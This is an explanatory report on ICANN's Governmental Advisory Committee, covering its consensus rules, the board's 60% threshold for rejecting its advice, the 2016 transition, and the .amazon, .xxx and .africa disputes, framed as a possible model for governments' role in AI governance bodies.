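# ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee as a model for the role of governments in AI governance bodies

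## What is the Governmental Advisory Committee, and how much weight does its advice carry?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private nonprofit in California that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and ordinary users help make its policy, and a board with 16 voting directors makes the final decisions. Governments have no vote on the board but advise it through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The board can reject the committee's advice, but it has to give reasons, and rejecting some advice also requires a larger majority than usual. The arrangement interests people who design AI governance bodies because it gives governments a formal place in an organisation they do not control.

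### ICANN and the root zone

Every address on the internet must be unique so that computers can find each other (ICANN, 2026). People mostly use names instead of numeric addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the names into numbers, starting from the end of each name. To find example.org, a computer first has to look up who runs .org in the root zone, the single master list of top-level domains (the last parts of internet names, such as .org or .com). A top-level domain missing from this list does not work for ordinary users. Anyone may publish a rival list, but almost nobody would reach the names on it because nearly all network operators rely on the root zone.

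Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN coordinates the assignment of names in the root zone and may negotiate and enforce contracts to do so. A company that wants to run a new generic domain therefore needs ICANN's agreement and must accept its terms. Under the same bylaws, ICANN has no regulatory authority from governments and may not regulate the content that websites carry. No statute or treaty backs its decisions, which take effect through the root zone and its contracts.

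In 1998 the United States chose to give this job to a private corporation rather than an intergovernmental organisation, where only governments decide. The US Department of Commerce argued in a policy statement that June that a private process would be more flexible than a governmental one and could keep up with a fast-changing network. The preamble to the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025) dates from the handover and preserves some of that reasoning. It lists the principles ICANN committed to (stability, competition, private bottom-up coordination and representation) and gives "lessening the burdens of government" as one of the corporation's purposes.

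In the same preamble, however, governments describe the naming and addressing system as a public resource and assert ultimate policy authority over country domains such as .fr or .br. The advisory committee was a compromise under which ICANN would run the system and governments would have a recognised channel for objections on grounds of law or public policy. The US government meanwhile kept its oversight of the root zone until 2016.

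### Who sits on the committee and how it agrees

Membership is open to every national government and to "distinct economies as recognised in international fora", wording that avoids the question of statehood. Each member appoints one accredited representative and may add an alternate. Both must hold an official post whose main function is to develop or influence public policy, so a government cannot send an outside consultant. Under the committee's operating principles, intergovernmental organisations take part as observers, who can join discussions but not vote. ICANN's bylaws also let the committee invite them to become members, and Principle 54 of the operating principles gives the bylaws precedence where the two texts differ.

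The committee's principles describe it as "not a decision making body" (Principle 2) and give it no legal authority to act for ICANN (Principle 5). It cannot sign contracts, add domains to the root zone or remove them.

Members elect their chair and five vice-chairs by secret ballot when there are more candidates than posts, and they can change the Operating Principles by a simple majority of those present. For advice, however, the committee seeks consensus under Principle 47, which defines it, following United Nations practice, as "general agreement in the absence of any formal objection". A government can let a text it dislikes pass by staying silent, but one formal objection stops the text from becoming consensus advice, however many others are in favour. The chair must then convey to the board "the full range of views expressed by members".

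A member's absence does not invalidate a decision, and the principles rule out proxies. One third of the voting members make a quorum, so the committee can adopt consensus advice with two thirds of its members absent. "Consensus" is therefore a weaker guarantee of worldwide support than the word suggests, but it is still a very demanding standard for the governments that attend.

A frustrated majority could rewrite Principle 47 to let the committee adopt advice by vote, but it would gain little. Under the bylaws, the board needs a raised majority to reject advice only when the committee adopted that advice without formal objection. The board would still not need one to reject advice that passed on a vote over objections.

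### The path of a piece of advice

The board must request the committee's opinion when a policy under consideration affects public policy concerns. It must also give the committee's chair timely notice of proposals that raise such concerns and are going out for public comment. The committee can raise an issue with the board on its own initiative, and may recommend new policies or changes to existing ones.

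The committee usually gives its advice in a communiqué, the statement it issues at the end of a meeting, or otherwise in a formal letter. *Convening a Trilateral Dialogue to Address Domain Registration Data Accuracy during ICANN86* (Nicolas Caballero, 2026) is a letter from the committee's chair to the heads of the board and of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the group within ICANN that writes policy for generic domains. In either case, ICANN's bylaws require a clear and unambiguous written statement with a rationale, and the committee has to state whether its advice is consensus advice.

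The GNSO gets to comment on the governments' criticism of its policies before the board settles its response. In July 2026 the GNSO's council sent the board a review of the committee's latest communiqué, and Tripti Sinha (2026), who chairs the board, thanked the council in a published letter.

If the board follows consensus advice, it must determine whether the advice was a material factor in its decision. If it was, the board must name the advice in its resolution. Naming it bars the committee from voting if other ICANN groups challenge the decision, a rule known as the "GAC carve-out".

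Refusal takes longer. Section 12.2 of the bylaws sets out two levels of duty, which the internet policy observatory Digital Watch, in *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*, laid out soon after they came into force:

- The board must duly take into account any advice on public policy, whether or not a member objected to it. If the board acts inconsistently with the advice, it has to inform the committee and state its reasons.
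- Consensus advice gets the same treatment and more. The board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60%. After a rejection, the two sides must negotiate promptly and in good faith, with the aim of a solution that both can accept.

If those talks fail, the board issues a final decision and explains why it did not follow the advice. That ends the matter inside ICANN, since Section 12.2 provides no appeal to governments and no second vote at a higher threshold. The section also sets no deadline for the talks, so a dispute can last as long as both sides keep negotiating.

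According to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*, committee members discussed at two successive meetings whether to adopt procedures for three possible types of advice, one of which was consensus advice. The current Operating Principles do not divide advice into types this way. When members do not reach consensus, the principles provide only for the chair to report the range of views.

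ICANN has other advisory committees, including one on security and one for individual internet users. The board must give every advisory committee a timely response explaining what it did and why, but only the governments' committee can force a 60% vote and a round of negotiation. Its members also choose their own representatives and chair, whereas the board appoints the security committee's members and chair.

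BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that the text of the bylaws does not give the committee a veto. The bylaws set out how the board may lawfully proceed after negotiations break down, which would make no sense if the board needed the committee's agreement. On this reading, due consideration is a duty to pay attention and give reasons. That seems right as an account of the text, but it leaves open how much pressure a board feels in practice when governments are united. The dispute over .amazon is better evidence on that.

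The same commentary notes that under the procedure's last clause, a final rejection of the advice does not affect committee members' rights and obligations in public policy. A government that loses at ICANN can still legislate, regulate or go to court at home. The board knows this when it weighs the advice, so a government with a large market has some leverage that is not in the voting rules.

These rules come from Article 12 of the bylaws, as amended in November 2023. The Empowered Community (2026), a body of five ICANN groups that can reject certain board decisions, has since approved further amendments, but these are to Articles 17 and 18, which cover oversight of root zone maintenance.

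### What the 60% vote amounts to

With all 16 voting directors present, the 60% threshold comes to 9.6 votes, so the board needs ten to reject consensus advice. That is one more than the nine needed for an ordinary decision.

The number of votes needed to reject the committee's advice depends on how many directors attend. A vote of the board means a vote of the directors present unless the bylaws specify a share "of all Directors", and the 60% rule doesn't include that wording. Directors who attend but abstain still count in the total, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against rejection.

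Policy recommendations from the GNSO can be harder for ICANN's board to reject than the Governmental Advisory Committee's advice. Under Annex A of ICANN's bylaws, the board must adopt a recommendation that the GNSO's council passed by a supermajority, unless more than two thirds of the board determine that the policy is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If the recommendation fell short of a supermajority, a simple majority of the board is enough to reject it.

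| Directors present | Ordinary decision | Rejecting consensus advice (at least 60%) | Rejecting a GNSO supermajority recommendation (more than two thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

When ten directors attend, the 60% rule and a simple majority both require six votes. The low figures in the bottom rows do not apply to every decision. Policies that substantially affect the operation of the internet or third parties need a majority of all directors, or nine of 16, regardless of how many attend.

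At full attendance, the thresholds for rejecting governments' consensus advice and GNSO recommendations also differ by a single vote. The larger difference is what happens if the board does nothing. A GNSO recommendation backed by a supermajority goes through unless enough directors vote to stop it, whereas consensus advice does not take effect by default. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), the recommendation behind the 60% rule, specifies that the rule creates no new obligation for the board to consider, vote on or implement the committee's advice. If nine of 16 directors vote to reject a piece of consensus advice, the rejection fails, but nothing in Section 12.2 then puts the advice into effect.

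The two thresholds can also conflict. If the GNSO's council recommends a policy by supermajority and the committee advises against it by consensus, a board that splits nine to seven can reject neither. It then has to build a larger majority or get the two groups to talk. This seemingly modest voting rule may have most of its effect in such cases, by making it harder for the board to choose between governments and the rest of the community.

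### How the committee used its powers in 2026

These procedures apply only when the committee produces consensus advice. The German trade newsletter Domain Brief reported in *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* ("Governments want stricter rules against abuse before new endings go online") that neither the June 2026 communiqué from Seville nor the October 2026 communiqué from Bali contained formal consensus advice to the board.

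In a letter of 30 June, Tripti Sinha (2026) acknowledged the committee's Seville communiqué on the board's behalf and counted eight "issues of importance" in it. These included abuse of domain names, registration data, support for applicants and the ad hoc blocking of domains. Section 12.2 of the bylaws has no category called "issues of importance", and an issue can trigger the 60% vote only if the committee presents it as consensus advice.

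According to Domain Brief, 67 members and eight observers attended the committee's meeting in Bali from 17 to 22 October. That met the quorum of one third of members, which would be 65 even if all 193 member states of the United Nations belonged to the committee. But well under half of the world's governments took part. The newsletter named Ian Sheldon of Australia as the new chair.

In its Bali communiqué, published on 26 October, the committee pressed several demands about domain abuse, the use of domain names for fraud and other attacks. ICANN is preparing to add a new round of top-level domains to the root zone, and the committee wants tighter rules in force before the first goes live. Under one of these rules, when a registrar (a company that sells domain names) finds that a customer's domain is abusive, it would have to investigate related domains, such as others held by the same customer.

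The committee also wants registrars to check a new customer's data and confirm an email address or telephone number before the domain starts to work. Registrars generally have 15 days to do this, but in some campaigns the malicious domains are active only very briefly. The committee, which had made this recommendation before, pointed to studies that associate earlier checks with less abuse. The registrars were willing to keep discussing the deadline, and the committee proposed continuing the talks until ICANN's next meeting, in Lisbon in March 2027. It proposed setting a new rule through either a formal policy process or changes to the registrars' contracts.

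The committee had to repeat its demand, which suggests that a demand without consensus advice behind it is easy to put off. But it got the registrars to discuss a rule that would cost them money, without a formal vote by anyone. Two communiqués are too few to establish a pattern, but they show governments working at ICANN much as other interest groups do, by raising a subject at meeting after meeting and tying it to a date that matters to the other side, while holding the 60% vote rule in reserve.

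## How did the 2016 transition change the power of governments?

Until 2016 the US government alone had a power over ICANN that the committee has never had. ICANN maintained the root zone and the other central registries of internet identifiers (the IANA functions) under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had to authorise each change to the root zone, after checking that ICANN had followed its procedures. The department could also give the contract to another organisation when it came up for renewal, so ICANN always had a reason to stay on good terms with the US government.

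In March 2014, NTIA announced that it would give up this role if ICANN's community could agree on an acceptable plan to replace it. One condition was that the plan could not be "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". NTIA's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016. An ICANN affiliate now performs the IANA functions under a contract with ICANN, and no government approves changes to the root zone.

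The condition ruled out handing the American role to the United Nations. It also made any change to the existing committee suspect, because governments might collectively gain the role that the United States had given up. According to the final text that ICANN published in February 2016, NTIA wanted the plan to avoid a "significant expansion of the role of governments in ICANN decision-making" and treated a scenario known as Stress Test 18 as a direct test of that.

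### Stress Test 18

A working group from across ICANN's community, including governments, was responsible for making the board accountable after US oversight ended. It wrote a series of stress tests, hypothetical scenarios for checking whether the community could still challenge the board. In Stress Test 18, governments change the Governmental Advisory Committee's rules so that it can adopt advice by majority vote instead of consensus.

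Before the transition, the bylaws required the board to look for a "mutually acceptable solution" with the committee whenever it departed from the committee's advice, even if many governments had opposed that advice. No other group in ICANN could force the board to negotiate. Only the committee's own Principle 47, which requires consensus, kept divided advice from reaching the board, and the committee could change that principle on its own.

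Under Principle 53, a member moves to revise the Operating Principles, another seconds the motion, and a simple majority of the members present opens the revision. After 60 days of consultation, a simple majority of those present at a later meeting can adopt the text. That would take 34 votes at a meeting the size of the one in Bali in October 2026, which had 67 members. A move away from consensus was plausible, since ICANN recorded that some members had already said they wanted one.

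The working group worried that the board would end up arbitrating between sovereign governments. It argued that compulsory negotiation made sense for disputes between ICANN and governments, but not for disputes among governments. Its solution was to leave Principle 47 alone and change the bylaws so that the board would have to negotiate only over advice to which no government had formally objected.

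### How two thirds became 60%

The raised threshold for rejecting advice began as a separate proposal to strengthen the committee. A joint working group of the board and the committee had recommended that the board need two thirds of its votes to reject advice, and a later review team repeated the recommendation. Both groups wanted to match the threshold for rejecting policies from the GNSO and its counterpart for country domains, the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO).

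ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014), posted for comment that August, turned this into a draft rule. A final decision against the committee's advice would have needed the votes of two thirds of all directors eligible to vote on the matter. With 16 eligible directors, that is 11 votes, regardless of attendance. The draft did not require the advice to have consensus.

That omission gave critics their best argument. ICANN's Noncommercial Stakeholders Group, which represents noncommercial internet users in the GNSO, pointed out that not every country belonged to the committee and not every member came to its meetings. If the committee switched to majority voting, a simple majority of it could defeat a policy that had consensus in the community and majority support on the board. In a committee of 180 members, 60 would make a quorum, and 31 of those could adopt advice that the board would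 need 11 votes to reject. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, feared that a majority of authoritarian governments would use the rule to do this, and wanted the United States to withdraw its support for the transition if ICANN adopted the rule.

NCSG had another objection, which applied whether or not the committee decided by majority vote. Governments can already join the GNSO's working groups and comment on drafts while a policy is being written. If their advice at the end counted for more, they would have less reason to take part early, and companies or campaigners who lost the argument in a working group could lobby the committee instead. Volunteers might then wonder why they should spend months on a policy that governments could easily overturn. Requiring consensus makes such lobbying less likely to succeed, but doesn't rule it out.

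The two-thirds rule was not added to the bylaws at that point, but it returned in 2015 as part of the bargaining over Stress Test 18. ICANN's *Responding to Stress Test 18* shows the old bylaw alongside the new draft, which raised the threshold, as governments wanted, but also set a fixed definition of consensus, which several of them resisted.

The governments that resisted a fixed definition of consensus had a reasonable case. In October 2015 the committee's communiqué from Dublin listed, among the points it had considered, the need for each advisory committee to keep its autonomy in defining consensus. A fixed definition would restrict only governments, and because it required the absence of *any* formal objection, a single country could deprive all the others of the right to negotiate. Supporters of the definition replied that only governments had that right in the first place. Probably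 no outcome could have fully satisfied both sides, because one saw the definition as a restriction on the committee and the other saw it as a condition attached to a privilege.

The negotiators tried several ways around the problem that autumn:

- Brazil proposed that each advisory committee should define consensus for itself, and that the board should need more than two thirds to reject the governments' consensus advice. Some participants thought this would bind the board more tightly without ensuring that the committee kept working by consensus.
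- Denmark and a group of European governments proposed two tiers. Advice without objections would take two thirds of the board to reject, while advice opposed by only "a very small minority" of members would take a simple majority. The board would have to negotiate in both cases.
- A compromise put forward on 24 November dropped the two-thirds threshold. The board could reject advice by simple majority, but would have to negotiate over any advice that had broad support and no "significant objection".

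None of these won enough support. NTIA's head, Larry Strickling, made a statement on the subject on 25 November. The next day, Denmark and Keith Drazek, a liaison from the group coordinating the transition plan, proposed the version that went into the draft of 30 November. This version kept the strict definition of consensus and the two-thirds threshold, and dropped the lower tier.

ICANN added notes to this draft as comments came in, and summarized the GNSO's response as "little support; strong opposition". Most of the GNSO's groups did not want a higher threshold at all. The committee for individual internet users supported the draft. The governments' committee had no consensus to support or object to it, so the rule under negotiation kept governments from taking a joint position on their own powers.

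The final text did not fully settle whether ICANN must follow consensus advice if its board votes on rejecting it but falls short of the threshold. The working group's lawyers thought it must. In their view, the best reading of the board's duty to take advice "duly into account" was that ICANN must not act inconsistently with the advice unless it follows the procedure for rejecting it. They suggested adding a sentence to make this explicit. The working group declined because the phrase had been in the bylaws for over a decade, and the final recommendation's disclaimer of any new obligation suggests that ICANN need not follow the advice in such a case. The question matters more when governments ask ICANN to do something the board would rather not do. When they advise against something, such as approving a domain, a board without the votes to reject the advice can't go ahead anyway.

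In January 2016 the working group reopened the question, and in early February settled on 60%. With all 16 directors present, 60% requires ten votes, one fewer than two thirds. Opponents of a higher threshold did not get the old simple majority back, but the compromise also included the GAC carve-out, which limits the committee's vote in the new Empowered Community.

| Version | Votes to reject advice at full attendance | Advice covered by a raised threshold | Advice the board must negotiate over |
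|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaws before the transition | 9 | None | All |
| Proposal of August 2014 | 11 | All | All |
| Draft of November 2015 | 11 | Consensus advice | Consensus advice |
| Final text of February 2016 | 10 | Consensus advice | Consensus advice |

Some in the working group objected to the final text because they thought it too restrictive and discriminatory towards governments. Others objected because they thought a committee with such a privileged advisory role should not also have a vote in the Empowered Community. At ICANN's meeting in Marrakech in March 2016, the committee reported that some delegations supported the whole package of reforms and others could not endorse it, but it did not object to the package going to the board.

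### The Empowered Community and the carve-out

The Empowered Community took over part of the job of keeping ICANN in check. It can reject certain board decisions, remove directors, and take ICANN to the Independent Review Process, in which a panel decides whether ICANN broke its bylaws or articles of incorporation. It must also approve changes to the most protected parts of the bylaws. Its five members, each with one vote, are the Governmental Advisory Committee, the GNSO, the ccNSO, the Address Supporting Organization (for the bodies that hand out numeric addresses) and the At-Large Advisory Committee (for individual users).

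This created a risk that governments could use consensus advice to push the board into a decision and then help to defend that decision when other groups challenged it. The carve-out prevents governments from helping to defend the decision.

Suppose the committee advises by consensus that ICANN should pay for a service to help police trace the owners of abusive domains. The board agrees, puts the money in the annual budget and names the advice in its resolution. Other groups want to reject the budget because of that item. Normally this takes the support of four of the five members, with no more than one objecting. If the carve-out simply excluded the committee, the four remaining groups would have to be unanimous, and any one of them could save the board's decision by abstaining. The bylaws therefore lower the bar to three supporters, again with no more than one objection. (The limit on objections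 is redundant here, because three supporters out of four leave at most one group to object.)

Where the Empowered Community already needs only three supporters, the number stays at three. The committee can still argue its case in either situation, but its view does not count towards the result.

Under the bylaws that ICANN amended in 2023, the committee keeps its vote in several cases:

- The advice behind the decision was not consensus advice, even if it was a material factor.
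- The decision matched consensus advice, but the board determined that the advice was not a material factor. Consensus advice that arrives in an ordinary consultation, alongside comments from every other group, does not trigger the carve-out merely because the board's decision agrees with it.
- Other groups want to recall the whole board. The carve-out then applies only if an independent review panel has found that the board broke the bylaws or articles of incorporation in carrying out consensus advice.

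The board itself decides whether governments' advice was a "material factor", a term the bylaws do not define. A board that expected a challenge and wanted governments on its side would have some reason to conclude that their advice was not a material factor.

### Did governments gain or lose?

The United States clearly lost power, and did so by choice. Other governments became more equal to it, since no single state now has a special position in running the root zone, but they did not inherit the power it gave up. Most of the new checks on ICANN belong to the Empowered Community, where governments have one of the five votes.

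The committee gained a vote in the Empowered Community. It can't block anything alone, because one objection is never enough, but if it doesn't support a decision that needs four supporters, all the other groups must. Digital Watch reported on governments' discussions in mid-2017 about how to use this vote. Negotiators had worked hard to keep majority voting out of the committee's advice to the board, but one suggestion was to settle its position in the Empowered Community by simple majority, on the reasoning that a vote there is not advice. Where the committee could not agree, it would abstain.

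When all directors attend, the board now needs one more vote to reject the committee's consensus advice, but it no longer has to negotiate over advice that lacks consensus. The committee must also now give a rationale for its advice, and anyone harmed by a board decision can challenge it before an independent review panel, even if the board was following governments' advice. So governments are somewhat stronger when none of them objects and distinctly weaker when some do. On the rules alone, this looks like a small net loss for the committee as a source of advice, partly offset by its new vote. Fears of a government takeover in 2014 were reasonable given that year's proposal, but they do not fit the rules that came into force.

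Power also shifted between governments. The strict definition of consensus helps countries that are content with how ICANN works, because one objection is enough to strip advice of its special protection. Countries that want a larger role for governments need every other member to refrain from objecting. However, the final recommendation left the committee free to decide how members raise objections, and gave the example of a rule that would stop a single country from maintaining an objection that no other country joined. A majority could adopt such a rule under Principle 53, so a single country's veto is much less secure than it appears.

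### The revision of 2026

In June 2026, at ICANN's meeting in Seville, members used Principle 53 to propose modest changes to the Operating Principles. According to ICANN's transcript (2026), the Netherlands moved to revise them and Canada seconded, with support from Egypt and Uganda. Ian Sheldon of Australia and Guo Feng of China, who led the working group on the text, presented the changes as administrative. The revision would shorten the preamble, replace references to the committee's secretariat, which no longer exists, with "support staff", and close the numbering gap left by the missing Principles 37 to 39. Principles 47 and 53 may therefore be renumbered. Sheldon and Guo described no change to how the committee adopts advice.

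A simple majority would have been enough to open the revision, but the chair, Nicolas Caballero, asked several times whether anyone objected and went ahead when nobody did. The committee had changed the terms of its chair and vice-chairs through the same procedure the year before. Uncontroversial edits are weak evidence, but they suggest that members prefer general agreement even where their rules allow a majority vote.

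The 60-day consultation was due to end in August, and a GAC timetable listed possible adoption at the October meeting in Bali. Domain Brief's report on the Bali communiqué does not mention a decision on the revision. In Seville, Sheldon had told members that the working group was also considering "a raft of other amendments" for a later round. An amendment to how members raise objections would matter far more than the numbering, because it could reopen the question that the 2016 negotiators left to the committee.

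## What has the advice achieved in disputes such as .amazon?

Governments kept Amazon from getting the top-level domain .amazon for more than seven years, but the company eventually won it. Such disputes are rare. Fewer than 20 of the more than 1,900 applications ICANN received in its 2012 round of new domains drew advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee, according to testimony in the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017), the arbitration ruling in Amazon's case.

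### The objection to .amazon

Amazon applied in April 2012 for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It already had trademarks on the name in over 170 countries. ICANN's Applicant Guidebook, the rules for the round, protected listed geographic names, some of which a company could get only with the consent of the governments concerned. "Amazon" was on none of the lists, and the application scored 41 out of 41 in ICANN's initial evaluation.

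The guidebook also let governments object to names that were not on the lists. A single government could file an Early Warning to notify the applicant of a concern, but this had no further effect. The committee could advise by consensus that an application should not proceed, which created a "strong presumption" that the board should refuse it.

Brazil and Peru filed an Early Warning about the .amazon application in November 2012. They argued that giving a private company exclusive rights would prevent public-interest uses of the domain, such as protecting the Amazon region or bringing together websites about its people. They added that the name matched part of the English name of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization (ACTO), which represents the region's eight countries, and that the application lacked those countries' support.

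The committee first took up the objection in Beijing in April 2013. According to the trade news site Domain Incite, it failed to reach consensus there only because the United States refused to agree. The United States held that governments have no sovereign rights over geographic names. NTIA's *U.S. Statement on Geographic Names in Advance of ICANN Durban Meeting* (2013) repeated this view but said the United States was willing to "abstain and remain neutral" on .amazon and six other names, so that the committee could object by consensus if no other government was opposed. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, pointed out that ICANN's rules permitted all seven names and that no treaty gave governments the right to control them.

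At the committee's meeting in Durban that July, Brazil and Peru led the opposition, and about 18 other delegations supported them, nearly all without giving reasons of their own. Peru's representative wrongly stated that "Amazon" was on the guidebook's list of geographic names, and nobody corrected this. The chair, Heather Dryden, asked whether anyone opposed a consensus objection, saw no one, and declared the matter decided. The Governmental Advisory Committee's *GAC Communiqué* (2013) reported that 59 members attended the Durban meetings, so about a third of them spoke in favor of the objection, and it became consensus advice because the rest stayed silent. The communiqué gave no reasons for the advice.

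After the United States changed its position, the committee objected to only some of the seven names. They included .thai, which ICANN refused that September, as Murphy (2013) reported for Domain Incite. The committee cleared .persiangulf and asked ICANN to put three others on hold until the parties reached agreements.

ICANN's board took ten months to act on the .amazon advice. It commissioned a French law professor, Jérôme Passa, who found no legal rule obliging ICANN to refuse or grant the application. Amazon offered to reserve sensitive terms such as "Amazonia" within its domain for the region's governments, and not to oppose them if they applied for .amazonia or .amazonas. On 14 May 2014 a committee of directors, acting for the board, refused the application. In ICANN's *GAC Advice on .AMAZON (and related IDNs)* (2014), the directors acknowledged that they did not have the governments'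 rationale, and cited the strong presumption and the arguments in the Early Warning.

### What the panel expected of the board

Amazon challenged the refusal through the Independent Review Process in March 2016 and won in July 2017. The three arbitrators applied the July 2014 bylaws, not those adopted in 2016.

Akram Atallah, an ICANN executive who had attended all seven meetings at which the directors discussed the application, testified that it would have gone ahead but for the committee's advice, and that such advice set a bar "too high for the Board to say no". On questions of public interest, the board did not substitute its own opinion for that of the region's countries. The panel concluded that the directors had treated a strong presumption as a conclusive one. In effect, they had given governments a veto that ICANN's rules did not provide.

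According to the panel's reasoning, the board must find a public policy reason in the record for the advice, even if the committee has not supplied one, and judge for itself whether that reason is well founded. If it can't find one, it must investigate further before refusing an application. It must also explain its decision so that anyone reviewing it can tell whether the board exercised independent judgment.

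The panel then looked for a good reason itself. Peru's claim about the geographic list was false, and Passa's report had already rebutted the legal claims. The overlap with ACTO's English name was unlikely to mislead anyone. The remaining possibility was that someone might one day want .amazon to promote the region's environment or culture. The panel accepted this as a public policy concern but found no evidence of harm. Nobody else had applied for the name, and alternatives such as .amazonia were available. Amazon had also traded under the name for nearly two decades without any sign of damage to the region. Under the guidebook, the fact that the applicant would get the domain instead of the objector was not enough by itself to establish harm.

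This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Brazil had told the committee that it objected "as a matter of principle", and a test of material harm does not fit a claim about who should decide what happens to a shared name. But the panel did not rule out cultural objections. Howard Matz, the arbitrator who dissented in part, wrote that the committee had every right to raise cultural sensitivities. He suggested that Brazil and Peru, which had simply asserted the concern, could have supported it with opinion surveys, statements from indigenous communities, or submissions from historians and scientists.

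All three arbitrators agreed that the old bylaws did not require the committee to give reasons. Because it gave none, the board had to work out and defend a rationale that governments had never stated.

The panelists disagreed about whether Amazon had been entitled to a hearing. Amazon had asked to distribute written material to the committee, and the chair had refused. The majority held that ICANN's duty of fairness bound the committee, which therefore had to accept at least a written statement from an applicant who asked to make one. It did not accept lobbying individual governments between meetings as a substitute, since they might have motives unrelated to the merits of the application. The majority therefore gave the advice less weight.

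Matz thought this went beyond the panel's job of reviewing the board. He also doubted that the refusal had made any difference. Amazon had put its case to Germany, Australia, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg before the committee decided, and he urged his colleagues to recognise that "Amazon is Amazon". Matz's account of Amazon is more realistic, but the majority's rule matters more for applicants who can't lobby four governments.

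The panel also rejected some of Amazon's other arguments, holding that the company had objected too late to changes in the guidebook and dismissing a complaint of discrimination. A Brazilian oil company had obtained .ipiranga, named after another famous Brazilian waterway, but no government had objected to that name, so the board had never had to decide on it. Whether a geographic name ran into difficulty depended heavily on whether a government chose to object.

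The panel recommended that the board promptly reconsider Amazon's applications and, if it decided to let them proceed, confer with the committee within 60 days. It did not award Amazon the domain. ICANN had to pay the costs of the arbitration, including $163,045.51 that Amazon had already advanced, but each side paid its own lawyers.

### From the ruling to the contract

In October 2017 the board asked the committee for the public policy reasons behind its advice, but the committee never supplied them. In November, at its Abu Dhabi meeting, the committee advised ICANN to keep facilitating talks between Amazon and the ACTO countries, aiming at a "mutually acceptable solution to allow for the use of .amazon". The committee was no longer asking for a refusal and now envisaged .amazon in use, though it gave the countries more talks with no deadline.

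Amazon was willing to protect a list of names and give the countries a minority position in any policy-setting body, but the countries wanted what Domain Incite described as an essential veto over how Amazon used the domain. They rejected Amazon's latest offer in September 2018. The board lifted its refusal the next month, and ACTO's request for it to reconsider failed in January 2019. ICANN's chief executive scheduled further discussions, but they never took place. *Amazon beats South America! Dot-brand contracts now signed* (Murphy, 2019) attributes this largely to Venezuela's political crisis, which had divided ACTO.

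In March 2019 the board gave the parties four more weeks to reach agreement. They did not, and on 15 May the board accepted Amazon's proposal. According to ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019), the board held that the Abu Dhabi advice had superseded the Durban advice, and that over a year of facilitation had satisfied the Abu Dhabi advice. On that view the board was following governments' advice, so it needed neither a 60% vote nor negotiations with the committee.

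The wording of the advice supports the board's reading, because the committee had asked the board to facilitate talks and could not oblige anyone to agree. But that reading also suited the board, since all eight countries still objected. At its next meeting, in Marrakech, the committee asked the board to explain in writing whether and why its decision complied with the advice, as the GNSO Council (2019) recorded in its review of the communiqué.

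The committee's position weakened further that November, when the United States withdrew its support for the consensus. Murphy noted that Amazon hired David Redl, a former head of NTIA, as a consultant around the same time, though the timing alone does not show that one caused the other. ICANN's *amazon Registry Agreement* (2019) is dated 19 December.

The contract includes safeguards that governments can enforce through a dispute procedure. ACTO and its eight members can each use one .amazon domain for non-commercial purposes, and they can have up to 1,500 culturally significant names blocked. The countries got no share in running the domain. The nine working domains make these terms more generous in one respect than Amazon's offer before the 2014 refusal, so the years of resistance did win something. The countries did not think it was enough, and in August 2020 they asked for thousands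 more blocked names (Murphy, 2020, *Countries ask Amazon for thousands more domain blocks*). They later declined the domains that Amazon offered to reserve for them, and Brazil told the committee in June 2022 that the award was incompatible with the sovereign rights of the Amazon peoples (Murphy, 2022, *Amazon governments not playing ball with Amazon's .amazon*).

### .xxx: approval despite the governments

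The board had already gone against the committee once, over a domain for pornography. ICM Registry applied for .xxx in March 2004, in a round that required each applicant to represent a defined community. ICANN's evaluators thought ICM did not, but the board opened contract negotiations anyway in June 2005. The committee said in March 2006 that it opposed the domain. A year later the board refused the application, partly because ICM had not resolved governments' concerns about offensive content and vulnerable people.

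ICM then became the first applicant to use the Independent Review Process. In February 2010 the panel found, by two to one, that the board had accepted in 2005 that ICM met the community requirement, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with neutral, objective and fair policy. The panel called its ruling advisory, but the board still reversed its position. It formally consulted the committee on 17 March 2011 and approved .xxx the next day.

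ICANN's *Rationale for Approving Registry Agreement with ICM's for .XXX sTLD* (2011) acknowledges that the decision "differs from some of the GAC advice". But the committee had never explicitly told the board not to approve the domain, as Domain Incite noted, so ICANN could maintain that it was not overruling governments.

The board was also badly divided. Nine directors voted in favour, according to the Internet Commerce Association's *ICANN Board Locks Down New gTLD Timeline, Approves .XXX Contract*. If the same question arose today over consensus advice and all 16 directors attended, ten votes would be needed.

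### .africa: a ruling without the domain

Two organizations applied for .africa in 2012. DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA) was a nonprofit registered in Mauritius, and ZA Central Registry (ZACR) was a South African company supported by the African Union Commission. The committee objected to DCA's application, and the board refused it in June 2013. DCA's founder, Sophia Bekele, now cites such disputes to argue against using ICANN as a model for AI governance.

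DCA asked for an independent review that October. ICANN called DCA's case "exceedingly weak" and refused to put the rival application on hold. On 24 March 2014, with the review still pending, it signed a contract with ZACR. The panel then ordered ICANN to stop processing .africa, according to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015). Unlike the panel in the .xxx case, this one held that its rulings were binding. The panel remarked that if ICANN wanted a process "with no teeth", it should at least tell applicants before they spent money on it.

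In July 2015 the panel found that the board had broken ICANN's rules. ICANN's *Independent Review Panel Finds in Favor of DCA Trust* (2015) lists among the panel's main concerns that the committee had given no rationale for its objection and ICANN had not asked for one. Domain Incite's *New gTLD program thrown into chaos as ICANN loses .africa case* reports that the committee's former chair, under oath, had described its practice of giving vague advice as "creative ambiguity". Vague wording makes it easier for governments to agree, but the board then has to guess what they agreed on.

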